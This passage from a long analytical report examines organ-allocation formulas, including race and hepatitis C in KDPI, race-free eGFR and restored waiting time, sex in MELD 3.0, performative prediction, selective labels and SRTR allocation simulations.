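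Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review is complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford will lead its implementation. Rowe coauthored both of Attia's critical studies, so the people in charge know about the criticism. Implementation may still be slow, since PSC Support complains that NHSBT had left some agreed changes undone for more than five years. Until a new system proves fair, the charity wants centers to keep choosing who gets livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because doctors have used that freedom to help patients whom the score disadvantages.

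*Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use. NHSBT has already changed its age priorities for hearts, announcing on December 2, 2026, that children would get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

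## Race and sex in the formulas

The British liver score favors older patients because age predicted death on the waiting list in past data. American formulas have used race and sex similarly. Predictions based on such variables can be accurate on average but wrong for many individuals. The variables can also become outdated, or be crude substitutes for something doctors could measure directly.

Since 2022, the OPTN has changed three formulas for this reason. It removed donor race and hepatitis C from KDPI, and it removed race from the kidney-function estimates that determine when a patient starts to accrue waiting time. It also added the patient's sex to MELD, the formula used for livers.

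### Why race and hepatitis C counted against a kidney

The original KDRI, which KDPI converts to a percentile, was based on transplants performed between 1995 and 2005. In those data, kidneys from Black donors and kidneys from donors with hepatitis C each failed sooner than others with the same recorded characteristics. The formula therefore added 0.18 to the sum for a Black donor and 0.24 for a donor with hepatitis C, which raised the estimated risk of failure by 20% and 27%, respectively. Either factor could add up to 20 points to a donor's KDPI, according to Booker's *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (2025), the OPTN's six-month report on the removal of both factors.

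Miller, Poff and colleagues (2025), in *Updating the kidney donor risk index*, refitted the old formula to 50,769 transplants from 2018 to 2021. The weight for hepatitis C fell to −0.04, not significantly different from zero. Drugs that treat the infection had changed the prognosis, and after a successful trial in 2017 surgeons increasingly gave infected kidneys to uninfected patients. The weight for race fell only to 0.15.

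The OPTN removed the hepatitis C term because it was obsolete. Race still predicted failure, but the OPTN removed it too because it considered race a poor proxy for genetic differences. Miller and colleagues write that a racial group's average can't be assumed to describe one of its members. Removing both variables barely reduced overall accuracy, with the c-statistic staying at about 0.6. The new formula took effect on October 31, 2024.

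### The first six months

Booker compares the six months before the change with the six months after it.

| Donors | Median KDPI before | Median KDPI after | Non-use before | Non-use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 69% | 58% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| White | 57% | 64% | 29.7% | 30.3% |
| Hispanic | 46% | 54% | 23.8% | 22.9% |
| With hepatitis C | 68% | 57% | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| Without hepatitis C | 56% | 63% | 28.9% | 28.5% |

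Overall non-use barely changed, from 28.9% to 28.7%. The fall in non-use among Black donors amounts to about 51 kidneys out of 2,075, and the rise among donors with hepatitis C to about 34 out of 1,339. If hospitals decided on every kidney independently, chance alone would produce a change as large as the first about one time in 13, and as large as the second about one time in six. The true uncertainty is greater because a donor's two kidneys are often either both used or both unused.

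Oki, Ray and colleagues (2026) looked at nearly the same months in *Early evaluation of temporal trends in discard of deceased donor kidneys* and found no significant change in non-use overall, for Black donors or for donors with hepatitis C. Once they accounted for other risk factors, a high KDPI was associated with non-use, but the donor being Black was not associated with it in either period. Hospitals may have been responding to the score, or to the medical problems behind it, more than to race itself.

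In September 2025, the OPTN's minority affairs committee expected its next report to cover a full year (OPTN, 2025). The worrying six-month figure for infected donors' kidneys was probably noise, because it had disappeared in the one-year analysis by He and colleagues. The larger gain for Black donors' kidneys persisted in that analysis. He and colleagues also found that out-of-sequence placements fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, but the federal crackdown on skipping is a more obvious cause than the new formula.

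The change has had little visible effect on who receives kidneys. Black patients received 35.6% of deceased-donor kidney transplants before it and 35.3% after. They receive about half of the kidneys from Black donors, so they stand to gain if hospitals stop refusing good kidneys from those donors.

### Why other donors' scores rose

KDPI is a percentile, so one group of donors can't move down the scale without others moving up. Suppose 100 donors are ranked from lowest to highest risk, and a white donor is 57th. If a new formula moves three Black donors from above the white donor to below, the white donor becomes 60th, although that donor's kidneys haven't changed.

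Booker applied both formulas to the same donors and compared them with the same reference population. There are four allocation bands, and the new formula moved 11.1% of donors to a better one and 11.7% to a worse one. It moved 34.4% of Black donors and 47.9% of donors with hepatitis C to a better band.

Re-ranking explains only part of the rise in white donors' median KDPI from 57% to 64%. The later donors were also riskier by the old formula, which would have given them a median KDRI of 1.54, up from 1.47 for the earlier group. On the old scale, that increase alone would have moved the median KDPI to about 61%, so roughly four of the seven points came from riskier donors and three from the new formula. Comparing each group's median KDRI under the formula in use at the time hides this increase in risk, because the new formula gave the later group a median of 1.48.

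The same shift makes the results within each band misleading. Non-use of kidneys above 85% fell from 69.9% to 66.4%, and it also fell in the two middle bands, but total non-use was flat because more donors were now in the high bands. The share above 85% rose from 20.7% to 23.4%, well above the 15% expected if donors resembled those in the reference year. When Booker groups kidneys by KDRI instead, non-use rises slightly in the middle of the range.

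Miller and colleagues had predicted roughly this result. They estimated that dropping race and hepatitis C from the formula would have led hospitals to use about 39 more kidneys from Black donors over four years, but about 46 fewer from other donors. The revision made the scores less dependent on race, but there was little reason to expect it to solve the problem of unused kidneys.

### A late start in the queue

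Race in the kidney-function formula affected patients more directly. The formula estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, mainly from creatinine, and the result is called eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate). US patients who aren't on dialysis can start accruing waiting time only when their eGFR falls to about 20.

Starting in 1999, standard equations raised the estimate of kidney function for Black patients. Researchers had found higher creatinine in Black participants and attributed it to greater muscle mass, since muscle produces creatinine. WHYY reports that the adjustment was based on some studies with few Black participants and a false theory about creatinine, and that it could overstate kidney function by as much as 16%.

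Suppose a Black patient's eGFR, calculated without race, reaches 20 in January 2018 and is falling by 2 points a year. With the 16% adjustment, the laboratory reports 23.2. The reported figure doesn't reach 20 until the unadjusted one has fallen to 17.2, in about June 2019. A white patient of the same age and sex with identical blood tests would have started waiting 17 months earlier, and that gap would remain for the rest of the Black patient's wait.

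The delay is longer for people whose disease progresses slowly. With a decline of 1 point a year, it would be almost three years, and with a decline of 4 points a year, about eight months. The race-free equation that replaced the old one in 2021 also changed other weights, so the real delays differed somewhat. A patient could also lose the chance to avoid dialysis by getting a transplant first.

### Giving the time back

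In mid-2022, the OPTN required hospitals to use race-free estimates for new registrations. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this did not help Black patients already on the list. In January 2023, the OPTN therefore ordered every kidney program to search its records for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier, and to request the waiting time they had missed.

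The credit could add years to a patient's waiting time. Durham (2025), in *Is the patient Black?*, describes Jazmin Evans, a doctoral student in Philadelphia who had been on dialysis for four years when she received a letter about the policy in March 2023. Her hospital raised her total waiting time to about eight years, and she had a kidney transplant that July.

Two Philadelphia hospitals in the Jefferson system adjusted the waiting time of 405 patients, and 122 of them have received transplants sooner as a result, according to Pooja Singh, who directs nephrology there. Singh told Durham that these patients would have received kidneys anyway, perhaps a year or two later. The adjustment therefore shortened their wait, which is a major benefit for someone on dialysis, but it did not produce 122 extra transplants.

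Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports a national study in which more than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) calls the design quasi-experimental, meaning it had no randomized comparison group. But waiting time directly affects the ranking, so the policy was likely to have some effect.

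Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the gain did not reduce transplants for other groups. Their totals may not have fallen, since the number of transplants was growing, but a kidney that goes to a patient who has moved up would usually have gone to someone else. The loss was probably spread too thinly to detect, and the patients it affected had been ahead partly because of the faulty equation.

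Missing records were the largest limitation. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one hospital were eligible for review.

| Result of the review | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already left the list | 26 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

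Patients who were credited with extra waiting time gained a median of 1.7 years, though one gained 21. Patients needed an old blood test to prove that they had been eligible earlier. Those who had seen a doctor regularly were more likely to have one, so the remedy probably worked worst for patients who had received little care.

Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra time in the year after the policy began, according to *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026), which reports research by Jesse Schold. The share varied among centers. Schold suggests that some centers may have been better at finding old tests or may have had more patients who qualified.

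The benefit was also temporary by design. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that the gains have since flattened. Garimella describes the policy as repaying a historical debt, which hospitals can do only once per patient.

### Reaching the list at all

Even a fair formula can rank only the patients whom doctors have put on the waiting list. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure*, a meta-analysis, found that Black patients had 0.80 times the odds of white patients of joining a waiting list, 0.46 times the odds of getting a transplant before dialysis, and 0.40 times the odds of getting a kidney from a living donor. The difference for kidneys from deceased donors was not statistically significant.

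Racial differences in access to transplants after listing have changed. *Access to transplant for African American and Latino patients* (2025) found that Black candidates had less access to deceased donors' kidneys than white candidates between 2015 and mid-2023, before adjustment for other factors. In the six months before the KDPI revision, however, Booker counts 48.8 deceased-donor kidney transplants per 100 years of active waiting among Black candidates and 42.8 among white candidates. These rates suggest that much of the remaining disadvantage arises before listing. They don't prove that the list now favors Black patients, because many of them arrive after years on dialysis, which earns them priority, and the rates leave out time when a candidate is temporarily inactive.

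The formula contributed to that earlier disadvantage too. Doctors used the same inflated estimates to decide when to refer Black patients to a kidney specialist, so some of these patients reached the transplant system late or not at all. Restored waiting time can't help a patient who died before joining the list, and Durham notes that no database records such deaths.

### Creatinine and women with liver disease

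Muscle mass also affects MELD scores. Women have less muscle than men on average and so produce less creatinine. A woman's blood test can therefore look better than a man's even when their kidneys are equally damaged.

For example, suppose a woman and a man are equally sick, but her creatinine is 1.2 and his is 1.5. If their other results are the same, the original formula ranks him higher by 9.57 × ln(1.5 ÷ 1.2), or about 2.1 points. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that estimate women's scores are up to 2.4 points too low.

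*Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites evidence that women on the liver list had 30% higher odds of death than men. It also reports that women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterward. The switch to MELD's objective blood tests seems to have widened an existing gap. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* says that MELD created the disparity, which is hard to reconcile with the 9% gap before MELD.

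MELD 3.0, which the OPTN adopted in July 2023, gives every adult woman 1.33 extra points. It also lowers the maximum creatinine value from 4 to 3 and changes how some of the test results are combined. Compared with the previous version, it moves 15% of women and 4% of men into a more accurate risk group.

Women face obstacles besides creatinine. They are smaller on average, so more of the available livers are too big for them. They also receive fewer exception points, because liver cancer is more common in men. Di Napoli and colleagues cite a proposal to add one or two points for the shortest 8% of female candidates. Unlike creatinine, height can disadvantage a woman whose urgency is ranked correctly, because she may still wait longer for a liver that fits. Extra points would compensate for that, but they would make MELD a less accurate measure of urgency.

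### Did MELD 3.0 help women?

Women's access to transplants improved in the first year of MELD 3.0 compared with the year before (Plasencia, 2025, *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report*).

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from the list for a deceased donor's liver | 2,899 | 3,666 | 5,282 | 5,601 |
| As a share of all removals | 59.5% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
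| Median MELD at transplant | 29 | 28 | 27 | 27 |

The number rose by 26% among women and 6% among men. A larger supply of livers can explain both increases, but not such a large difference between them. Women's transplant rate is now slightly higher than men's, but women still have a higher median score at transplant, and the gain among the smallest patients was not statistically significant.

Removals because of death or severe illness didn't change significantly. The simulation behind MELD 3.0 had predicted only 62 fewer deaths out of 7,850, a fall of less than 1%, and an effect that small could easily go undetected in a year of national data.

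Allison Kwong of Stanford, who helped develop MELD 3.0, told The Hospitalist that women's waiting-list deaths and transplant rates are now closer to men's. Di Napoli and colleagues, however, conclude that the score failed to close the survival gap for women.

Di Napoli and colleagues' figures don't support such a firm conclusion. Before the change, 92.94% of women and 93.89% of men survived 180 days on the list, a gap of 0.95 percentage points. Afterward the figures were 92.26% and 92.77%, a gap of 0.51 points. The gap nearly halved, but the margins of error are wide enough that it may not have changed. They also describe both comparison periods as 443 days long, but the dates they give span about 324 and 417 days.

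A more basic problem is that the analysis stops following patients when they leave the list, including for a transplant. If MELD 3.0 helps women mainly by getting them livers sooner, a study of survival while waiting will miss much of the benefit. A better test would follow everyone from listing and count deaths before and after transplant.

### The case for keeping what predicts

The statistical objection to dropping race from KDPI is that the formula now makes a known error. Black donors provided 13.4% of the transplants that Miller and colleagues studied. If the other weights stay about the same, removing a race weight of 0.15 means Black donors' kidneys will fail about 14% faster than the formula predicts, and other kidneys about 2% more slowly. The omitted weight equals about nine years of donor age past 50. Patients who accept these kidneys bear the extra risk, and about half of them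 are Black.

The c-statistic can stay the same while the estimates become less accurate for a minority of donors, so an unchanged c-statistic doesn't fully answer this objection. Miller and colleagues compared predicted and actual failures within racial groups and found no substantial deterioration, which is more reassuring.

The stronger argument for removing race from the formula is that it is probably a proxy for something more specific. It isn't enough that a group average doesn't describe every individual, because that is equally true of age and high blood pressure, which remain in the formula. One candidate for what race stands in for is APOL1, a gene with variants that raise the risk of kidney disease and occur mostly in people with recent African ancestry. Suppose 15% of Black donors carry a genetic risk that doubles the failure rate, and the rest have no added risk. The group's average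 failure rate would then be 15% higher, almost exactly what the race weight implies. The race term would overstate the risk for 85% of Black donors and badly understate it for the others. A genetic test would be fairer and more accurate than using race.

Both equations for estimating kidney function have errors. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the race-free equation, found that on average it underestimates measured kidney function in Black people and overestimates it in others, both by a little under 4 points. The old equation overestimated it in Black people. The OPTN therefore had to decide which error was worse. Starting a patient's waiting time a little early seems less harmful than starting it a year or two late, though it can disadvantage other patients in the queue.

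A blanket objection to group averages in formulas also applies to MELD 3.0, which gives women extra points. A muscular woman gets them even if her creatinine was never misleading, but a frail man who has lost most of his muscle does not. The argument for the points is that the link between sex, muscle and creatinine is well established, and that leaving sex out measurably disadvantaged women. Di Napoli and colleagues suggest replacing creatinine with eGFR, which would represent kidney function more accurately. But the standard eGFR equation also includes sex, so the calculation would still use a group average.

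Measuring cystatin C, a protein that depends less on muscle, can reduce reliance on such averages, but it may not equalize access. In UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds*, Elaine Ku reports that an equation combining cystatin C with creatinine still left racial differences in the waiting time patients could accrue before dialysis, while the race-free creatinine equation did not. This is possibly because kidney disease seems to progress faster in Black patients, leaving them less time between reaching the threshold and needing dialysis. An earlier study by Ku found that letting Black patients register at a slightly higher level of kidney function might make access more equal, though this would bring race back into the rules, this time to give Black patients an earlier start.

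## When a score changes the data it is judged by

SRTR fitted the current kidney formula to transplants from 2018 to 2021. Each of those kidneys already had a KDPI when a hospital accepted it, so an earlier version of the score influenced which kidneys were in the data. Removing race from the formula doesn't fix this, because any score used in choosing kidneys would have the same effect.

### Predictions that change the outcome

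A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinarily, a modeler looks for the settings θ (a formula's weights, for instance) that give the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population with D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on a model with settings θ. They call the average error on that distribution the performative risk:

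PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is for one case. Changing θ changes the predictions and also the cases used to judge them, so there are two ways for a model to be the best one available:

- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with every model judged on the data that its own use would produce.
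- A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model's use produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.

Strategic classification, as when heart centers choose treatments partly for priority, is a special case.

### A forecast of non-use

Suppose that hospitals leave 30% of a certain kind of kidney unused when they see no forecast. A company then displays the predicted chance of non-use with each offer. Surgeons become wary of kidneys that others are likely to refuse, and the result is:

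Non-use = 0.30 + 0.25 × displayed forecast

The company starts with the historical figure of 30% and retrains after each round.

| Round | Displayed forecast | Non-use that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 39.4% |
| 3 | 39.4% | 39.8% |
| Eventually | 40% | 40% |

At 40% the forecast is stable and perfectly calibrated, meaning that the predicted share of kidneys goes unused. An auditor who compared forecasts with results would find no error, even though only 30% of the kidneys would have gone unused if hospitals had not seen the forecast.

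A helpful forecast could leave the same records. Suppose that non-use would be 60% without a forecast, and that OPOs respond to a high forecast by calling hospitals earlier, so that non-use is 60% minus half the forecast. Retraining again settles at 40%, but here the forecast has lowered non-use by 20 percentage points. Calibration can't distinguish the two cases, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the forecast.

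If the loss is squared error, the optimal forecast in the harmful case is 35%, which is lower than the stable forecast. After a 35% forecast, 38.75% of kidneys go unused, so the forecast is almost four points too low. Its performative risk is still slightly lower, at 0.23875 compared with 0.24 at the stable point, because it keeps non-use further from 50%, which makes it slightly easier to predict whether each kidney will be used.

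The stable and optimal forecasts barely differ here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. Neither forecast minimizes non-use, which would be lowest if no forecast were shown. Performative risk, as defined here, measures prediction errors rather than lost kidneys, so even the optimal model can be a poor proxy for what patients need.

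The 0.25 in this example is invented. The closest measurement is the 5.8-point gap in non-use between kidneys with and without the "high KDPI" label, which may also reflect the rules attached to the label. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* already presents an index that estimates the probability that a British liver will go unused. The paper proposes it for research, where it could help compare hospitals or choose livers for a trial. Showing it to surgeons with each offer could create the loop described above.

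### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the distribution can move when the model's settings change by one unit.
- β is a limit on how sharply the slope of the loss can change as the data or the settings change.
- γ is a minimum for how strongly the loss curves upward around its lowest point.

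The condition means that people must not react too strongly to a change in the model, relative to how firmly the data determine the best settings. In the kidney example, ε is 0.25, and β and γ are both 2 for squared error, so the condition holds easily. The distance from 40% shrinks by three-quarters in each round.

If people react too abruptly to a change in the forecast, retraining may never produce a stable one. Suppose a forecast of at least a 50% chance that a kidney will go unused triggers a rescue effort that always places it, while a lower forecast leads everyone to relax and the kidney is always lost. After a round of high forecasts, no kidneys go unused, so retraining lowers the forecast to zero. Every kidney then goes unused, retraining raises the forecast to 100%, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

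A further result is that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change for each unit of change in the data. Retraining a model is therefore almost as good as finding the optimum when people barely react to it.

These are theorems, which Perdomo and colleagues illustrate with a simulation of loan applicants. Applying them to organ allocation would require an estimate of ε, which would be hard to get. The theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data. In US transplantation, the sharing rules, hospital payments and OPO grades have all changed since 2020, so the same KDPI formula could produce different data from one year to the next.

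### Accurate and harmful

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. It therefore stops treating patients with fast-growing tumors, who have a worse outlook, even though radiotherapy was helping them most because their tumors respond better to radiation.

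The numbers below are invented to fit that story, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Slow-growing tumor | Fast-growing tumor |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months if everyone is treated | 70 | 45 |
| Alive at six months if only slow-growing tumors are treated | 70 | 25 |

Twenty more people die under the new policy, but the c-statistic rises from 0.63 to 0.73 because the two groups' results are now further apart. The c-statistic is the measure of ranking accuracy used for KDPI. A hospital that monitored only this number would think the model had improved.

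A calibration check would show an error at first, because the model predicted that 45% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive and only 25% did. The usual response is to retrain the model. The retrained model would predict 25% and pass the check, but the patients would still go untreated.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed outcomes. Either doctors treat each group as before, or they have changed treatment only where it has no effect. But if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and save them, its predictions will look worse afterward, and a hospital might mistakenly withdraw it.

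The proofs cover a simple case in which patients differ by one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The paper's simulations suggest that the harm doesn't require unusually large treatment effects. These results show that an accurate model can be harmful, but the paper has no data from a hospital where one caused harm.

One US rule could produce a milder version of the same effect. It gives the candidates with the best predicted survival priority for the kidneys expected to last longest, and those kidneys probably help them live longer. A model that ignored kidney quality would then seem to predict survival better than it does, because its own ranking had helped decide who got the better kidneys. Adjusting for KDPI would remove only part of this error, because KDPI is a weak predictor.

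### Outcomes that nobody sees

Often the outcome is missing altogether. Statisticians call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with the formal treatment in machine learning. Medical researchers had long known a similar problem, verification bias, in which only the patients doctors choose to test receive a definite diagnosis.

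*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) models data in which researchers observe the true outcome Y* only if the decision D equals 1. The decision may depend on recorded features X and on unrecorded ones U, such as what a surgeon sees on the kidney's surface. If U also affects the outcome, the cases with known outcomes can differ from the others in ways that no adjustment for X will correct.

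For kidneys, D is the decision to transplant. Suppose 100 kidneys have the same high KDPI. Surgeons accept 40 that look sound, and 32 of them still work after five years. If only 30 of the other 60 would have lasted that long, the true five-year survival rate for the whole group is 62%, but the registry shows 80%. If surgeons refused the 60 only because of the score, those kidneys might have done as well as the others, and the registry would still show 80%.

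A transplant also hides what would have happened to the recipient without one. Suppose 40 of 100 very sick liver patients would die within three months if they had to wait. Surgeons quickly transplant 75 of the 100, and 10 of the remaining 25 die. The records now show 10 waiting-list deaths among 100 patients. The old ranking kept that number low by getting most of these patients transplants quickly, so a modeler who took 10% as the risk of waiting would give such patients far too little priority.

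Modelers know about this problem. *The ETKidney simulator* (2025) describes a program that simulates kidney allocation in Eurotransplant. It gives more weight to patients who remained untransplanted even though they were likely to receive a transplant. In the liver example, each of the 25 would count as four people, which gives the correct total of 40 deaths. The older American simulators match each recipient to a similar patient who is still waiting, according to *Completing the status updates streams for transplant recipients*.

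Both methods assume that the recorded facts capture the relevant differences between patients who get organs and those who don't. If the 25 patients were still waiting because they were too weak for surgery, 20 of them might die, and the same weighting would give 80 deaths instead of 40.

Missing outcomes make retraining less reliable too. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the stable model as its settings allow, even when its use doesn't change the population. In their example, every applicant would repay a loan, but the lender accepts only the 10% who share a certain feature. Retraining then gives that feature the greatest possible weight, although it would get none if the data were complete. The example is deliberately extreme and shows only that this failure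 can happen.

One proposed method is to assume a range for each rejected case's chance of a good outcome and choose the model that does best in the worst case. In a lending simulation, this came close to the results with complete data. To use the method for kidneys, researchers would need a believable range for how long unused kidneys would have lasted.

### One kidney used, its pair left

When only one of a donor's kidneys is transplanted, its outcome is one guide to how the other might have performed. Sumit Mohan, Syed Ali Husain and colleagues examined US donors from 2000 to 2015 and found 7,625 who had one kidney transplanted and the other left unused (American Society of Nephrology, 2017).

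The transplanted kidneys generally did well, though somewhat worse than those from donors whose kidneys were both transplanted. Of the transplanted kidneys with a KDPI of 60% or more, 83% still worked after one year and 51% after five, compared with 87% and 58% when hospitals had used both. An early report on the work, *Characteristics and Performance of Unilateral Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants* (Husain, Lee and colleagues, 2017), concluded that some of the refusals may have been inappropriate.

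The argument assumes that the unused kidney was about as good as its pair. That assumption is reasonable when hospitals refused the kidney because of the donor's medical history (7% of these cases) or because no recipient was interested (13%). It is weaker for unusual anatomy, physical damage or too many hours on ice, which together accounted for about 30%. Even biopsy results, the most common reason at 22%, can differ between a donor's two kidneys. Surgeons presumably transplanted the better kidney when the two differed, so its survival probably overstates how long the other would have lasted.

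The method also can't cover donors whose kidneys were both refused, and those may be the worst donors. McCracken, Jay and colleagues (2024) reported that cases where only one of a donor's two kidneys was used made up 10% of non-use. The share was higher in *Performance of Scores Predicting Adverse Outcomes in Procurement Kidney Biopsies*, where 45 of 149 unused kidneys (30%) came from donors whose other kidney was transplanted.

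That study found almost no difference between the donors of used and unused kidneys in age, diabetes, blood pressure or KDRI. This doesn't show that hospitals were refusing kidneys almost at random. The 45 donors who had one kidney used and the other unused are counted in both groups, which makes the groups look more alike. Surgeons may also have seen defects that the comparison didn't include.

Pairs are also useful when hospitals transplant both kidneys, because researchers can compare how two patients did with organs from the same donor. In *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants*, Matsuura, Nemati and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models predicted which recipient's kidney would last longer. All five, from simple formulas to neural networks, were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test could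 use only 11,952 of 55,759 pairs, because in the others it wasn't yet possible to tell which kidney had lasted longer. If models predict this poorly for kidneys that surgeons did transplant, their estimates for an individual unused kidney deserve little confidence.

### What French surgeons would have accepted

Another approach is to find doctors who accept more kidneys. *Disparities in Acceptance of Deceased Donor Kidneys* (Aubert, Reese and colleagues, 2019) compared 156,089 kidneys recovered in the United States between 2004 and 2014 with 29,984 recovered in France. US hospitals left 17.9% unused and French hospitals 9.1%, although French donors were older. The gap was widest for riskier kidneys.

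| KDRI | Non-use in the United States | Non-use in France |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 45% | 13% |
| 3 | 80% | 27% |
| 4 | 92% | 42% |

Aubert and colleagues fitted a model of French decisions based on KDRI and applied it to the American kidneys. Under the model, only 6.8% of the kidneys would have gone unused, and hospitals would have transplanted 17,435 more, or 62% of those that actually went unused. If each had lasted as long as transplanted US kidneys with a similar KDRI, the extra kidneys would have provided 132,445 years of function within ten years of transplant. Counting patients' deaths as failures reduced the estimate to 109,079 years.

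The study measured the difference in non-use between the countries, but its estimate of the years gained assumes that KDRI captures everything relevant about a kidney. Aubert and colleagues acknowledge that KDRI omits some factors, such as disease of the donor's blood vessels. They also excluded kidneys that surgeons never recovered. If French teams turn down more poor kidneys before the recovery operation, the kidneys in the French data will be better than their scores suggest.

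The 132,445 years are also not years of life gained, because some of the recipients would have survived on dialysis and others would have received a different kidney later. To estimate the net benefit, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same patients had they kept waiting, which can't be observed once they receive a transplant.

The reverse calculation is more persuasive because it uses kidneys with known outcomes. Under the American model, 25.2% of the French kidneys would have gone unused. French surgeons had transplanted most of these, and 87.5% of the transplanted ones still worked after five years, not counting patients who died with a working kidney. So kidneys with scores that often lead to refusal in the United States can work well.

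However, that survival rate is higher than the 83.5% for all US transplants in the study, so French patients or their care probably differed too. The simulation also picked the kidneys at random according to KDRI, while an American surgeon who examined them might have refused different ones.

The comparison can't show why the French accept more kidneys. *Cost-Effectiveness of Acceptable-Quality Deceased Donor Kidneys for Transplant in Older Candidates* notes that French hospitals face less regulatory scrutiny and that France prohibits biopsies of donated kidneys before transplant. Copying either policy alone might not produce French acceptance rates.

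### Simulations with fixed behavior

Before changing its rules, OPTN usually asks SRTR to simulate the effects. SRTR's software replays a past period, with real donors and candidates, under the proposed ranking. *Principles for simulating the organ allocation system* (Wood, Weaver and colleagues, 2024) explains that SRTR changes the allocation policy and holds everything else constant, including how doctors decide on offers. The paper defends this approach by arguing that nobody can reliably predict future behavior and that changing several assumptions at once makes the results hard to interpret. It also warns against reading the simulations as predictions.

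That warning matters because small changes in behavior can outweigh the effect of a policy. Suppose a new rule sends each kidney to up to 20 hospitals, and each has a 10% chance of accepting it. If their decisions are independent, 12% of kidneys will go unused. But if seeing more offers makes hospitals choosier and the chance falls to 7%, non-use will rise to 23%. A simulation that kept the old 10% would underestimate non-use by almost half.

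SRTR has checked its forecasts against actual results at least once. *Projection versus Reality* (Gustafson, Israni and colleagues, 2016) compared the simulated effects of the December 2014 kidney rules with the first nine months of data.

| Increase | Simulated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants in Black candidates | 1% | Nearly 6% |
| Transplants in Hispanic candidates | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Transplants in candidates whose antibodies rule out almost every donor | 2% | 9% |
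| Transplants in candidates with blood type B | 5% | 0.5% |
| Sharing of kidneys between areas | 2% | Nearly 10% |

The simulation got the direction of most changes right but often not the size. Gustafson and colleagues say the sizes were probably wrong because the software couldn't predict changes in which patients hospitals listed and which organs they accepted. Some of the gap may have been temporary, since new rules can produce a burst of transplants among patients who had waited a long time under the old ones. The simulation also used data on patients from 2010. Still, this forecasting error was measured, while the failures of retraining are theoretical.

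The previous version of SRTR's kidney simulation could not be used to study non-use because it included only donors from whom at least one organ was transplanted, Weaver, Wood and Pyke (2024) note in *KIPA2024_01 Simulation Analysis Report*. They tested several ways to add the other donors. The best method for kidneys counted an organ as unused after 1,000 refused offers and slightly overestimated how many kidneys hospitals would use. No method worked well for pancreases, and they advised OPTN's pancreas committee to evaluate new policies by other means.

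Even the improved version models hospitals' responses to offers using records from March 2020 to March 2023. It can't account for new reasons to accept or refuse organs, such as the IOTA payments that began in 2025. A simulation based on heart patients from before 2018 would likewise not have predicted the later surge in balloon pump use. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that more sophisticated models trained on historical data will fail in the same way if they don't account for incentives.

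Researchers can vary how they assume transplant centers behave, but the results then depend on those assumptions. In the simulations of *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025), making centers more willing to accept hearts greatly improved overall results. The same may be true in practice, but the refused hearts have no recorded outcomes, and the paper says it is unclear whether existing methods can correct for this kind of selection.

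### Testing for a self-fulfilling score

Comparisons around the KDPI cutoff offer some evidence that a label affects whether hospitals use a kidney. They don't show whether patients were worse off as a result, since some of the refused kidneys may have been bad. To show that KDPI is harmful and self-fulfilling, researchers would need to find that displaying it leads hospitals to refuse kidneys that would have helped their patients.

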